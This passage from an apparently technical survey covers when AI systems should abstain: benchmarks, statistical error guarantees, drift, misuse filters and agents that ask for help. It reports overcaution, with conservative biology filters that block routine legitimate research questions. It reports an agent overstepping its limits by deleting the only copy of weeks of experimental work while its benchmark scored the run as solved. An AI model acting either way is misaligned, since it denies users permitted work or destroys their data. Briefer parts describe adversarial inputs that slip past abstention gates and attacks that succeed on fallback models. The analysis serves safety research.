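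*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer these questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

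The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. In OpenAI's example, somebody knows the answer but the model doesn't. Many *AbstentionBench* questions have no definite answer as posed, so more knowledge doesn't settle them, and a model has to notice that something is missing or false. Similarly, in the UtilityBench results described earlier, the model that knew more declined fewer of the unanswerable questions.

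How well a model abstains depends both on how well it ranks its answers and on where it sets its threshold. Size may improve the ranking, as it did in Rabanser and Papernot's small test of Gemma 3 models. The threshold seems to depend mostly on later training and on instructions. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had almost the same full accuracy, yet one declined 63% of the plain questions and the other 3%, and adding a single sentence reduced the first figure to 1.5%. A benchmark that lets the model decide whether to answer measures ranking and threshold together, so a larger model can rank its answers better yet score no higher because its developer trained it to answer rather than abstain.

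A more capable model does not automatically come with a better gate. Operators need to reset the threshold for each new model, and a test of the old model is a poor guide to how often the new one will decline.

### Training a model to leave things out

Developers can also train a model to abstain. *High Accuracy, Less Talk* (Franzmeyer and colleagues, 2025) presents HALT, a method that teaches a model to abstain from parts of a response instead of the whole. HALT splits a pretrained model's responses into single statements or reasoning steps and checks each one against known answers. It then deletes the wrong parts, or cuts the response off with the words "Unsure from Here", and trains the model on the result. The model learns to include roughly as much as it can get right. A setting controls how cautious the model becomes.

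Franzmeyer and colleagues tested abstention in biographies, mathematics, programming and medicine. The most cautious setting raised the share of correct parts in the responses of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 51% to 87%, but the responses were only 53% as complete as those of the same model after ordinary training.

Partial abstention of this kind suits a biography, where ten true statements are useful without the eleventh. It helps much less in a proof or a program, where one missing step can make the rest useless, so a response that stops halfway should count in full toward the non-delivery rate. The reader can at least see where a cut-off response stops. Deleting a statement without saying so is not open abstention, because the reader can't know that the model withheld something and won't turn to a fallback for it.

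As with GPT-5-mini, a fair test of such training would also require the new model to answer every question, to measure how much of the gain comes from the predictor.

### Easy questions and inconsistent answers

The tests above use hard questions, so many failures are unsurprising. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy and gave them to 18 models. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants.

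On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a model had to get every variant in a family right on every repeat, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models in the main comparison scored 18.6% on this stricter test. Given four tries, the top five solved every family, which shows that they had the ability but didn't use it reliably.

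The drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. Each family has 16 answers, from four tries at each of four variants. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. So the errors cluster in certain families. That is encouraging for abstention, since a gate that detected the kinds of prompt where errors cluster could remove many errors with little loss of coverage.

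The success on repeated tries suggests one such gate. If a model that gives a wrong answer often gives the right one on another try, its answers will disagree, and a system can withhold them as in the SimpleQA experiment. A gate that releases an answer only when four tries agree would deliver every answer in the 85.8% of families where all the answers are right. In the other families, it would withhold answers to at least some prompts or release an error the model repeated. Some of the withheld answers would be to requests that a single try usually gets right. A system could instead use the extra tries to vote on the best answer, but that would change the predictor and might also lower the non-delivery rate.

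Kelly and colleagues measured consistency, and they did not ask the models for a confidence score or offer them credit for declining. Their results therefore don't show whether the models were less confident on the prompts they got wrong, which a gate that uses less compute by trying each prompt only once would require. The results also don't give the error rate on everyday easy requests, because the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots. The team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries.

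Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a picture in the same way each time, further reasoning starts from the same mistake, and repeated answers may agree and still be wrong. A team whose system has to count objects or read signs should therefore test whether repeated tries expose its errors. If they don't, the team needs a separate check on the image or a model with better visual perception.

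## Guaranteeing an error rate, and when the guarantee lapses

A benchmark score describes questions that a model has already answered, but someone who deploys a gate needs to know how often the outputs it accepts will be wrong on future requests. A threshold that meets its error target on one sample can miss it on the next, as Phillips and colleagues found when they set a strict target. Statistical methods add a margin for chance, so that the error rate among accepted outputs stays below a stated limit with a stated confidence. These methods work with any model and any confidence score, as long as future requests resemble the test data.

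### From a measured rate to a bound

Suppose a team fixes a threshold, runs the gate on a fresh sample of requests and marks the released outputs. Of n released outputs, k are wrong. The measured rate k/n may be too low, because a sample can contain unusually few errors by luck. The exact binomial bound allows for this. It is the error rate b at which a sample would contain k or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

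Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summed from j = 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j outputs out of n. If the true error rate is higher than b, a sample with this few errors occurs less than 5% of the time, so the bound is too low for at most one sample in 20.

If the 1,000 requests in the running example are such a sample, the gate that releases the high and medium groups makes 36 errors in 900 outputs, for a measured rate of 4% and a bound of about 5.3%. The gate that releases only the high group makes 6 errors in 600, for a measured rate of 1% and a bound of about 2%. With 60 errors in 6,000 outputs, the bound would fall to 1.2% at the same measured rate.

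### Choosing among many thresholds

The calculation assumes that the team fixed the threshold before looking at the sample. Teams usually want to use the sample to choose the threshold, which makes it more likely that a threshold with too high an error rate will pass by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have error rates slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The tests share a sample, so the real figure is lower, but a team that chooses the loosest passing threshold still tends to choose one that passed by luck.

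*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses binary search to limit the number of tests. The algorithm sorts the sample by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the bound is below the target, it tries a looser threshold next, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps. To allow for the repeated tests, each step gets a thirteenth of the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

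They tested this on an image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. With a target error rate of 1%, the gate released answers for 79% of the test images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses. With a target of 2%, one network answered for 59% of the images with an error rate of 1.9%.

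Geifman and El-Yaniv state these guarantees with 99.9% confidence, but the bounds they print are lower than those their formula gives. In the CIFAR-10 case, the sample used to set the threshold had about 31 errors among roughly 3,900 released images. If the true rate were 1%, a sample that size would contain 31 or fewer errors about one time in nine, so this result can't rule out a 1% rate with 99.9% confidence. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The error rates on the separate test images still stayed below every target.

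*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate is above the limit. The test computes the probability of seeing so few errors in the sample if the rate were exactly at the limit, and the threshold passes if that probability is small enough. The simplest way to correct for testing several thresholds is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ, the permitted chance of wrongly passing any threshold, by the number of thresholds.

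Fixed-sequence testing often wastes less data. The team orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds follow.

In their ImageNet example, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the limit on the accepted error rate at 15% and δ at 10%. They calibrated on 5,000 images, checked the result on 45,000 others, and repeated this for 100 random splits. If 4,000 of the 5,000 images pass a threshold, fixed-sequence testing accepts it with a measured error rate of up to about 14.3%. A Bonferroni correction for the 1,001 candidate thresholds would lower that maximum to about 12.9%, which would reduce coverage.

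They skipped thresholds that fewer than 25 images passed. With fewer than 15 released answers, even a perfect record can't rule out a 15% error rate at 90% confidence, so a sequence that began there would stop at once. A sequence that starts with the strictest threshold also fails immediately if a model's most confident answers are among its worst, even if a looser threshold would pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points and divide δ among them.

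### A recent method for language models

Dong and Shinnou (2026) applied the same ideas to language models in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They used semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per question, as the confidence score, and chose the loosest threshold whose upper bound on the error rate was below the target. They tested seven models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers. For each model, they split the questions in half at random 100 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to check it.

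The table gives results on CommonsenseQA for a target error rate of 5%, using the exact bound. The last two columns are averages over the splits where the method found a threshold.

| Model | Error rate without a gate | Splits with a threshold | Accepted error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 100 of 100 | 4.4% | 66% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 100 of 100 | 4.3% | 66% |
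| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 100 of 100 | 4.1% | 39% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 14 of 100 | 5.5% | 4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 0 of 100 | – | – |

The models that were wrong more often could meet the target only at lower coverage, or not at all.

Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't quite cover these experiments. It requires a fixed list of thresholds, with the permitted chance of error, δ, divided among them. The experiments test every score in the sample at the full δ. Dong and Shinnou describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but their printed algorithm continues after a failure, and the proof of fixed-sequence testing depends on stopping there. The low error rates measured for most models are still useful evidence, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

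The Vicuna-13B result shows why the wording of a guarantee matters. Dong and Shinnou's theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the limit, so finding no threshold counts as a success. With δ at 5%, a valid procedure could therefore return a threshold that exceeds the limit in 5 splits out of 100. If it found a threshold in only 14 splits, more than a third of those thresholds could exceed the limit.

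A certificate also depends on the rule used to mark answers right or wrong. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so the bound applies to errors by that definition. If the rule misses half of the real errors, the real error rate is twice the measured one.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees for one gate

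The methods above guarantee with high probability that a team's sample leads to a gate that meets the limit. Other methods guarantee only that the error rate meets the limit on average over all the samples a team might have drawn. Suppose nine samples in ten lead to a gate with a 0.5% error rate and the tenth leads to one with 5.5%. The average is 1%, so a guarantee of 1% on average holds, but one team in ten deploys the gate with the 5.5% error rate. A team that calibrates once and then serves millions of requests needs the high-probability guarantee. That guarantee still leaves a chance of δ that the gate exceeds its limit, and it doesn't limit by how much.

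Conformal prediction, a popular family of methods, usually gives a guarantee that holds on average. The system returns a set of answers that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. A designer can have the system release an answer only when the set contains exactly one. A released answer is wrong only when the set missed the right one, so the system releases wrong answers in at most 5% of all cases. The error rate among released answers can be much higher. If only 20% of sets contain a single answer and all the misses fall among them, a quarter of the released answers are wrong.

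Neither kind of guarantee holds within each group of users. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one group. A team can certify each group separately, but then each group needs its own full-sized sample.

### How many test cases a bound needs

A test needs the fewest outputs to certify a limit on the error rate when it finds no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n released outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

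| Limit on accepted error rate | Released outputs needed, no errors | Requests needed at 60% coverage | Released outputs needed, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 million | 4.7 million |

A limit of one in 10,000 therefore requires a labelled sample of 50,000 requests at 60% coverage. If the team has already fixed the threshold, it can label only the 30,000 released outputs. Choosing among 20 thresholds with the Bonferroni correction doubles the requirement to about 6/r. Increasing the confidence from 95% to 99.9% instead raises it to 6.9/r. Reducing the limit tenfold always requires ten times as many cases.

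A cruder formula can make certification impractical. Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured rate. With no errors and 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 150 million released outputs with Hoeffding's bound, compared with 30,000 with the exact bound. In their experiments at the 5% target, they often found no threshold with Hoeffding's bound where they found one with the exact bound.

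A system's error rate also has to be much lower than the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is half the limit, a test of 3/r cases contains 1.5 errors on average, and the chance of none is only 22%. At a tenth of the limit, the chance of passing is 74%. If a team finds one error and keeps adding cases until the bound passes, it again has several chances to pass by luck, so it has to plan for the extra tests in advance and correct for them.

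These numbers make a direct guarantee unattainable for rare and severe failures in most fields. If experts marked three million outputs and found no errors, that would certify only an error rate of at most one in a million, which still allows thousands of failures a day across billions of daily messages. The experts would also have to mark almost perfectly. If they wrongly marked one correct output in 10,000 as an error, they would record about 300 false errors.

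Targeted testing needs far fewer cases. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a potentially lethal drug dose. If a team tests 300 such requests and finds no errors, it can bound the error rate among them at 1%. Dangerous dosing errors then make up at most one in a million of all requests. These bounds hold only if the 300 are a fair sample of real dosing questions and the share of such questions stays the same. Targeted testing gives no information about failures nobody thought to test for. A 1% error rate on dosing questions may also be unacceptable to the patients concerned, however rare the errors are among all requests.

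The designer can also have the system decline every dosing question. The rate of dangerous dosing errors then can't exceed the share of requests that are dosing questions the gate misses, even if the model gets all of those wrong. The team only has to certify that the gate recognizes dosing questions, and labeling a question's subject is much easier than judging whether an answer is medically correct.

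### When the requests change

All of these guarantees assume that the test sample and future requests come from the same source. Dong and Shinnou's theorem also requires the model and its settings to stay fixed, so updating the model ends the guarantee.

A change in the mix of requests can break the guarantee. Suppose the gate, the model and the error rate within each group stay the same in the running example, but the high group shrinks from 600 requests to 300 and the medium group grows from 300 to 600. The gate still releases 900 outputs, but 63 of them are now wrong, 3 from the high group and 60 from the medium group. The accepted error rate rises from 4% to 7%.

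If the team knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can correct the error rate without marking new outputs. It weights each test case by the new share of that kind of request divided by its share in the test. Here the weights are 0.5 for the high group and 2 for the medium group, which gives the right answer of 7%. If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common, and the error rate within each kind stays the same, the wrong-output rate can rise at most k-fold. The correction fails for kinds of request that the test never included, because there are no test cases to weight. For instance, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 had no examples of COVID-19 in its training data.

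Drift is hard to notice without marking outputs. Coverage is easy to monitor, but in the example it stayed at 90% while the error rate rose. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) point out in *Calibrated Selective Classification* that many statistical tests can detect a change in the inputs, but such a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. Regularly marking a random sample of released outputs measures the error rate directly. By the arithmetic above, 300 marked outputs with no errors bound the current error rate at 1%.

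A developer can also prepare a gate for changes in the data. Fisch and colleagues altered their training data in many ways and trained a gate to withhold cases where the model's predicted probabilities became unreliable. On changes not included in training, the measured gap between predicted and true probabilities was 18% to 25% smaller than with gates based on ordinary confidence. Fisch and colleagues note that the same result isn't guaranteed for other changes. Rabanser and Papernot's error budget likewise puts unfamiliar inputs in its last, unexplained term.

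### Requests chosen to cause errors

Ordinary drift is undirected, but a person who wants the system to fail can search for one request whose wrong output the gate releases, then send it repeatedly. The accepted error rate on those requests is 100%, however low it was in the test.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with handwritten letters. The researchers trained SelectiveNet, a network with a built-in gate, on eight lower-case letters. For the hostile test, they took one misread example of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a barely visible change to a single pixel, then mixed these with an equal number of ordinary letters. The reported error rate rose from 0.02% on ordinary letters to 76.78% in the hostile test. The higher figure probably covers only the altered copies, because including the ordinary half would have kept it below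 50%. Coverage fell only from 79% to 76%, so an operator who watched only coverage would have seen little wrong.

A milder test mixed in capital letters, which the network had not seen in training. SelectiveNet abstained on 46% of the cases and made errors on only 0.81%. The gate handled inputs that looked unfamiliar but failed on inputs that looked normal individually and were suspicious only because there were so many of them.

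### Keeping a guarantee by withholding unfamiliar inputs

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee that holds under any change in the inputs requires either assumptions about the problem's structure or a system that is allowed to abstain. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first such guarantee for a broad range of problems. Their method uses labelled examples of ordinary inputs and an unlabelled batch of new ones, which may come from anywhere.

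The program trains a predictor on the labelled examples. Then it looks for another rule that agrees with the predictor on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It withholds its answer on every input where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the predictor on more than a small share ε of the new batch.

Few errors remain when the program stops. The labels contain no mistakes, so the true rule agrees with the predictor on every training example and is one of the possible alternatives. If the predictor's errors on the inputs still released made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the program could have chosen the true rule and would not have stopped. The program never withholds a training example, which implies that it seldom withholds other ordinary inputs.

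The method bounds two quantities: the wrong-output rate on new inputs and the share of ordinary inputs withheld. With n labelled examples and n new inputs, the share of ordinary inputs withheld is at most

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

and the wrong-output rate on new inputs is at most 2ε, both with probability 1 − δ. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the candidate rules are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way.

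With d = 10, 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the method may withhold outputs on up to 10% of ordinary inputs and give wrong outputs on up to 20% of new ones. With ten million examples, the limits fall to 1.2% and 2.3%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can improve on this square-root dependence on the number of examples, so halving both limits takes about four times as much data. For a network with millions of adjustable parameters, d can also be in the millions, and the formula then gives a bound above 100% even with ten million examples.

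The method doesn't guarantee high coverage on the new inputs. The share of new inputs withheld is at most the share withheld on ordinary inputs plus the statistical distance between the two sources, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. If 30% of new requests are of kinds that never appeared before, the gate may have to withhold that entire 30%. The accepted error rate can also be high when the gate releases little, because the guarantee applies only to the wrong-output rate.

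The program also needs to see a batch of new inputs before deciding which to leave unanswered, because it can't detect a repeated error from a single input. A chatbot can't wait for a batch because it has to answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that checking a day's inputs afterwards can still be useful, for example to flag images for inspection. They also assume that the right answer to a given input never changes, which isn't true in some cases, such as when a new law changes which images are illegal.

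Putting a price on abstention gives a better bound. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use Chow's costs, in which an error costs 1. Their program chooses which inputs to withhold so as to minimize the worst cost that any rule consistent with the training data could produce. The average cost per request is at most

cost of abstaining × statistical distance + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

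If each abstention incurs a loss of 0.05, 10% of new requests are unfamiliar, d is 10 and n is 100,000, the average loss is at most 0.005 + 0.0036, or less than 0.01. This bound holds on average over samples. Kalai and Kanade show that a high-probability version needs an extra term that shrinks only as 1/√n.

Noise weakens these guarantees. If the best available rule is wrong on 1% of both old and new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee that errors on new inputs and refusals on ordinary ones will both stay below about 3.5%. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an error rate of λ/η, ignoring constant factors, for a method that refuses a share η of ordinary inputs. Here λ measures how badly the best single rule fits the old and new labels. With λ at 1%, refusing 10% of ordinary inputs gives an error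 rate of about 10%, and refusing 20% gives about 5%.

Newer theory covers requests that arrive one at a time rather than in a batch. An attacker may insert any number of chosen requests among the ordinary ones. Mistakes count on any request, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes this as the online version of the problem that Goldwasser and colleagues studied.

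Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, worked out how many mistakes and needless abstentions are unavoidable. Both numbers are small if the system knows exactly how ordinary requests are distributed. For d = 10 and a million requests, such a system makes at most about 480 mistakes and needlessly abstains on two ordinary requests on average, however many requests the attacker inserts.

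If the system doesn't know the distribution, it may have to abstain needlessly much more often. To make at most M mistakes in T requests, it has to abstain needlessly on up to dT/M ordinary requests, apart from constant factors. With the same numbers, allowing 1,000 mistakes means up to about 10,000 needless abstentions, and allowing 100 means up to about 100,000, a tenth of all traffic. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method can do better in the worst case, even if the attacker has to fix the inserted requests in advance. They have similar results for some families of rules when the attacker can adapt along the way.

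These results require a fixed correct answer for every input, a family of rules with limited flexibility, and feedback on the right answer, at least after each prediction. In one of Blanchard and colleagues' examples, a processor predicts which branch a program will take, and the correct branch is soon known, but a chatbot's operator may never learn what a user did with an answer.

### Misuse filters

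A misuse filter is meant to block harmful answers, and a refusal counts as safe. The harmful-output rate depends on how many requests seek harm and what share of those the filter lets through, and people who want the system to fail influence both. If testers try 300 harmful requests and the filter stops them all, the 1% bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way, not to requests someone has selected because they get past the filter.

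The better the filter can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones (its discrimination), the less coverage it has to give up to reach a low error rate. Suppose a service receives 100,000 biology requests, 100 of them for help with a weapon. The numbers below are invented to show the pattern.

| Filter | Harmful requests released | Legitimate requests withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| Judges each request, lenient | 5 | 999 (1%) |
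| Judges each request, strict | 1 | 9,990 (10%) |
| Refuses all biology it recognizes | 0.1 on average | about 99,800 (99.9%) |

A filter that judges requests one by one has to distinguish a weapon-maker's question from a vaccine researcher's, and the text may not contain enough information to do so. The error caused by that missing information is irreducible noise. A filter that refuses the whole subject only has to recognize biology, and its guarantee depends less on the mix of harmful and legitimate requests. However, it turns away almost everyone with a legitimate question.

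Anthropic chose a position between these extremes when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its launch statement, Anthropic said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. The company had set the filters for these topics conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and it acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected this to happen less often as testing continued after the launch.

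The filters mainly disrupted work in a few professions. Silicon Canals reported that within a day or so, the biology filter was sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. Anthropic later wrote on a help page that a large fraction of biology queries with both peaceful and harmful uses may be sent there, and advised against using the stronger model for professional biology research or drug development.

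Anthropic's launch figure, that the filters act in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, is compatible with this. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filters acted in all of them, biology would add only two percentage points to the average. A session can also contain many requests, so the figure isn't the share of requests withheld. A biologist would need the rate for legitimate biology requests.

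Sending a request to a weaker model is abstention with a fallback. According to Anthropic's help page, the switch is meant to be visible, so the user can know that the stronger model did not answer. The total rate of harmful outputs includes those of the fallback, so the arrangement reduces harm only to the extent that the weaker model is less able to help with harmful requests or more likely to refuse them. The fallback can also be the weak point for other failures. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post about the later Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model.

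Knowing who is asking can reduce the number of legitimate requests that filters block, because vetting a customer provides evidence about intent that the text of a request may lack. Anthropic released the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the filters lifted in some areas, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure.

Comparing the paired releases can also show how much a filter lowers performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo attributes the difference to cybersecurity filters that acted on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

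## Tasks in which stopping can itself do harm

Abstaining does harm when people need a warning, as when a smoke alarm stays silent in a smoky room and leaves them asleep. It also does harm when a decision is urgent, or when an agent stops halfway through a task and leaves the rest in disorder. In a misuse filter, by contrast, every refusal can be counted as safe, because refusing to answer a weapon-maker gives them no help.

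Chow's rule still applies if the penalty for abstaining includes the harm that stopping does. *SafeVantage*, by Lewis, Guo and colleagues (2026), covers robots that search a house and report whether it contains a certain kind of object. The penalty is 5 for a wrong "yes", 2 for a wrong "no" and 0.5 for an abstention. If the chance that the object is there is q, the average penalty is 5(1 − q) for "yes" and 2q for "no". The robot therefore minimizes its average penalty by answering "no" when q is below 25%, answering "yes" when q is above 90%, and abstaining in between. If the penalty for abstaining were 1.5, the robot should never abstain, because one of the two answers would always have a lower average penalty.

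The harm from abstaining can be fixed for a single question, but in a longer task it changes as the work proceeds. Calling off a database migration before it starts does little harm, while stopping in the middle may leave two incomplete copies of the database.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a gate checks each one. If 0.1% of released steps are wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 released steps is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%. The gate also withholds some steps, and each one halts the task unless somebody helps.

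| Coverage per step | Tasks that finish without a stop | Requests per task if a helper answers each one |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 36% | 1 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 |

A gate with 99% coverage at each step still stops about four in ten tasks, and three-quarters of those tasks have already completed at least ten steps.

How much such a gate benefits users depends mostly on whether a helper handles the steps it withholds. Suppose the agent makes an error on 0.5% of steps without a gate, and the gate releases 99% of steps, of which 0.1% are wrong. The share of tasks that finish with an error falls from 22% to 3%, but the share that finish with every step right also falls, from 78% to 58%, because the gate stops the other 39%. If a helper handles each withheld step and errs on 5% of them, every task finishes and 93% have no errors.

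These figures assume that errors and stops are independent from step to step. Adding the per-step rates gives upper limits that hold without this assumption. If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% error rate, at most 5% of tasks can contain an error. If 1% of steps are withheld, at most half of tasks can stop. If the errors all fell in the same few tasks, only 0.1% of tasks would contain any. If the stops were concentrated in the same way, 99% of tasks would finish. Clustering therefore reduces the number of tasks affected, but each affected task has more errors or withheld steps.

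Real agents' errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a right one. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%.

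Suppose, for example, that an agent errs on 5% of steps that follow a correct step and 60% of steps that follow a wrong one. Each mistake then starts a run of 2.5 wrong steps on average, and about 11% of all steps are wrong. If errors were independent at that 11% rate, only 0.3% of 50-step tasks would be free of error. The actual share is 7.7%, because the chance of a first error depends only on the 5% rate. Assuming independence therefore underestimates both how often the agent finishes without error and how likely it is to err again right after a first mistake. A test that starts every step from a correct history would measure only the 5% rate.

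A gate should therefore aim to catch the first mistake, which is hard. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in records of agent runs. The best success rates were 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. A gate in use has less information than these models had, because it must decide before the consequences of a step are visible.

### Acting before the step that cannot be undone

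In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and so destroyed weeks of computing. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Only a gate that acted before the deletion could have prevented the loss, because withholding the agent's final report would not have restored the data.

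As in the drug-dose example, such a gate has to weigh the harm of an error as well as its probability. Suppose an agent can free disk space by either moving files to a holding folder or deleting them. Moving them has a 10% chance of displacing something still in use, which takes a minute to fix. Deleting them has a 0.1% chance of destroying three weeks of work. The expected loss is 6 seconds for the move and 30 minutes for the deletion. A gate that ranks actions by confidence approves the deletion first, though its expected loss is 300 times as large.

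Stopping also does less harm when the task can be reversed. If a program can restore the state from before the task began, an agent that stops at step 30 wastes some work but leaves nothing half-finished. If the program can't, the gate has to assess later actions as well as the next one. For example, a transfer that debits one account and then credits another must not stop in between, so the agent should ask before the debit. In a block of five steps with 99% coverage on each, a gate that checks one step at a time has about a 4% chance of stopping inside the block once it has begun.

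An error can be undone only if somebody notices it while a backup still exists, and agents often don't notice their own errors. Some actions, such as sending an email or crashing a car, can't be undone.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent that can't safely learn from its own worst mistakes has to learn from someone else. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when this is possible. Their agent faces T situations in turn. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T situations without a catastrophe.

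The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the number of steps T grows, both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks for help should fall to zero. The total risk therefore has to vanish, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrinks, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become rarer.

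What the agent learns from the mentor in one situation must also apply in similar ones, an assumption called local generalization. If the agent is in situation x but copies what the mentor did in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, for any agent that asks in a vanishing share of situations, there are cases in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe although the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so asking in one section doesn't help the agent in the others. Because the agent asks so rarely, it has to guess in most sections. Local generalization keeps the risk of each wrong guess small, but the number of guesses grows faster than the risk shrinks.

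The prospects are better if an ordinary learning program could learn the mentor's behaviour. One version of this condition requires a limited VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier, and situations that aren't too concentrated in a few places. The agent then uses such a program to predict what the mentor would do. However confident the prediction, the agent asks the mentor instead of acting if the present situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then to keep learning. The learning program keeps mistakes few and the distance rule limits the harm from each, so regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks both fall to zero.

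*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to tasks where actions change what happens later and the agent must also achieve something. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent without help can only guess which is which. With a mentor, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the fraction of the time it asks for help goes to zero.

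But it goes to zero very slowly. The number of requests grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Dimensions, n | Share of requests in a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A street scene or a computer's file system takes far more than ten numbers to describe. These figures are upper limits for one method whose agent starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues think that examples collected beforehand could greatly improve them. The method also needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody can yet supply for realistic inputs. And because regret compares the agent with the mentor, an agent that learns from a careless mentor may become equally careless.

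### Robots that ask before acting

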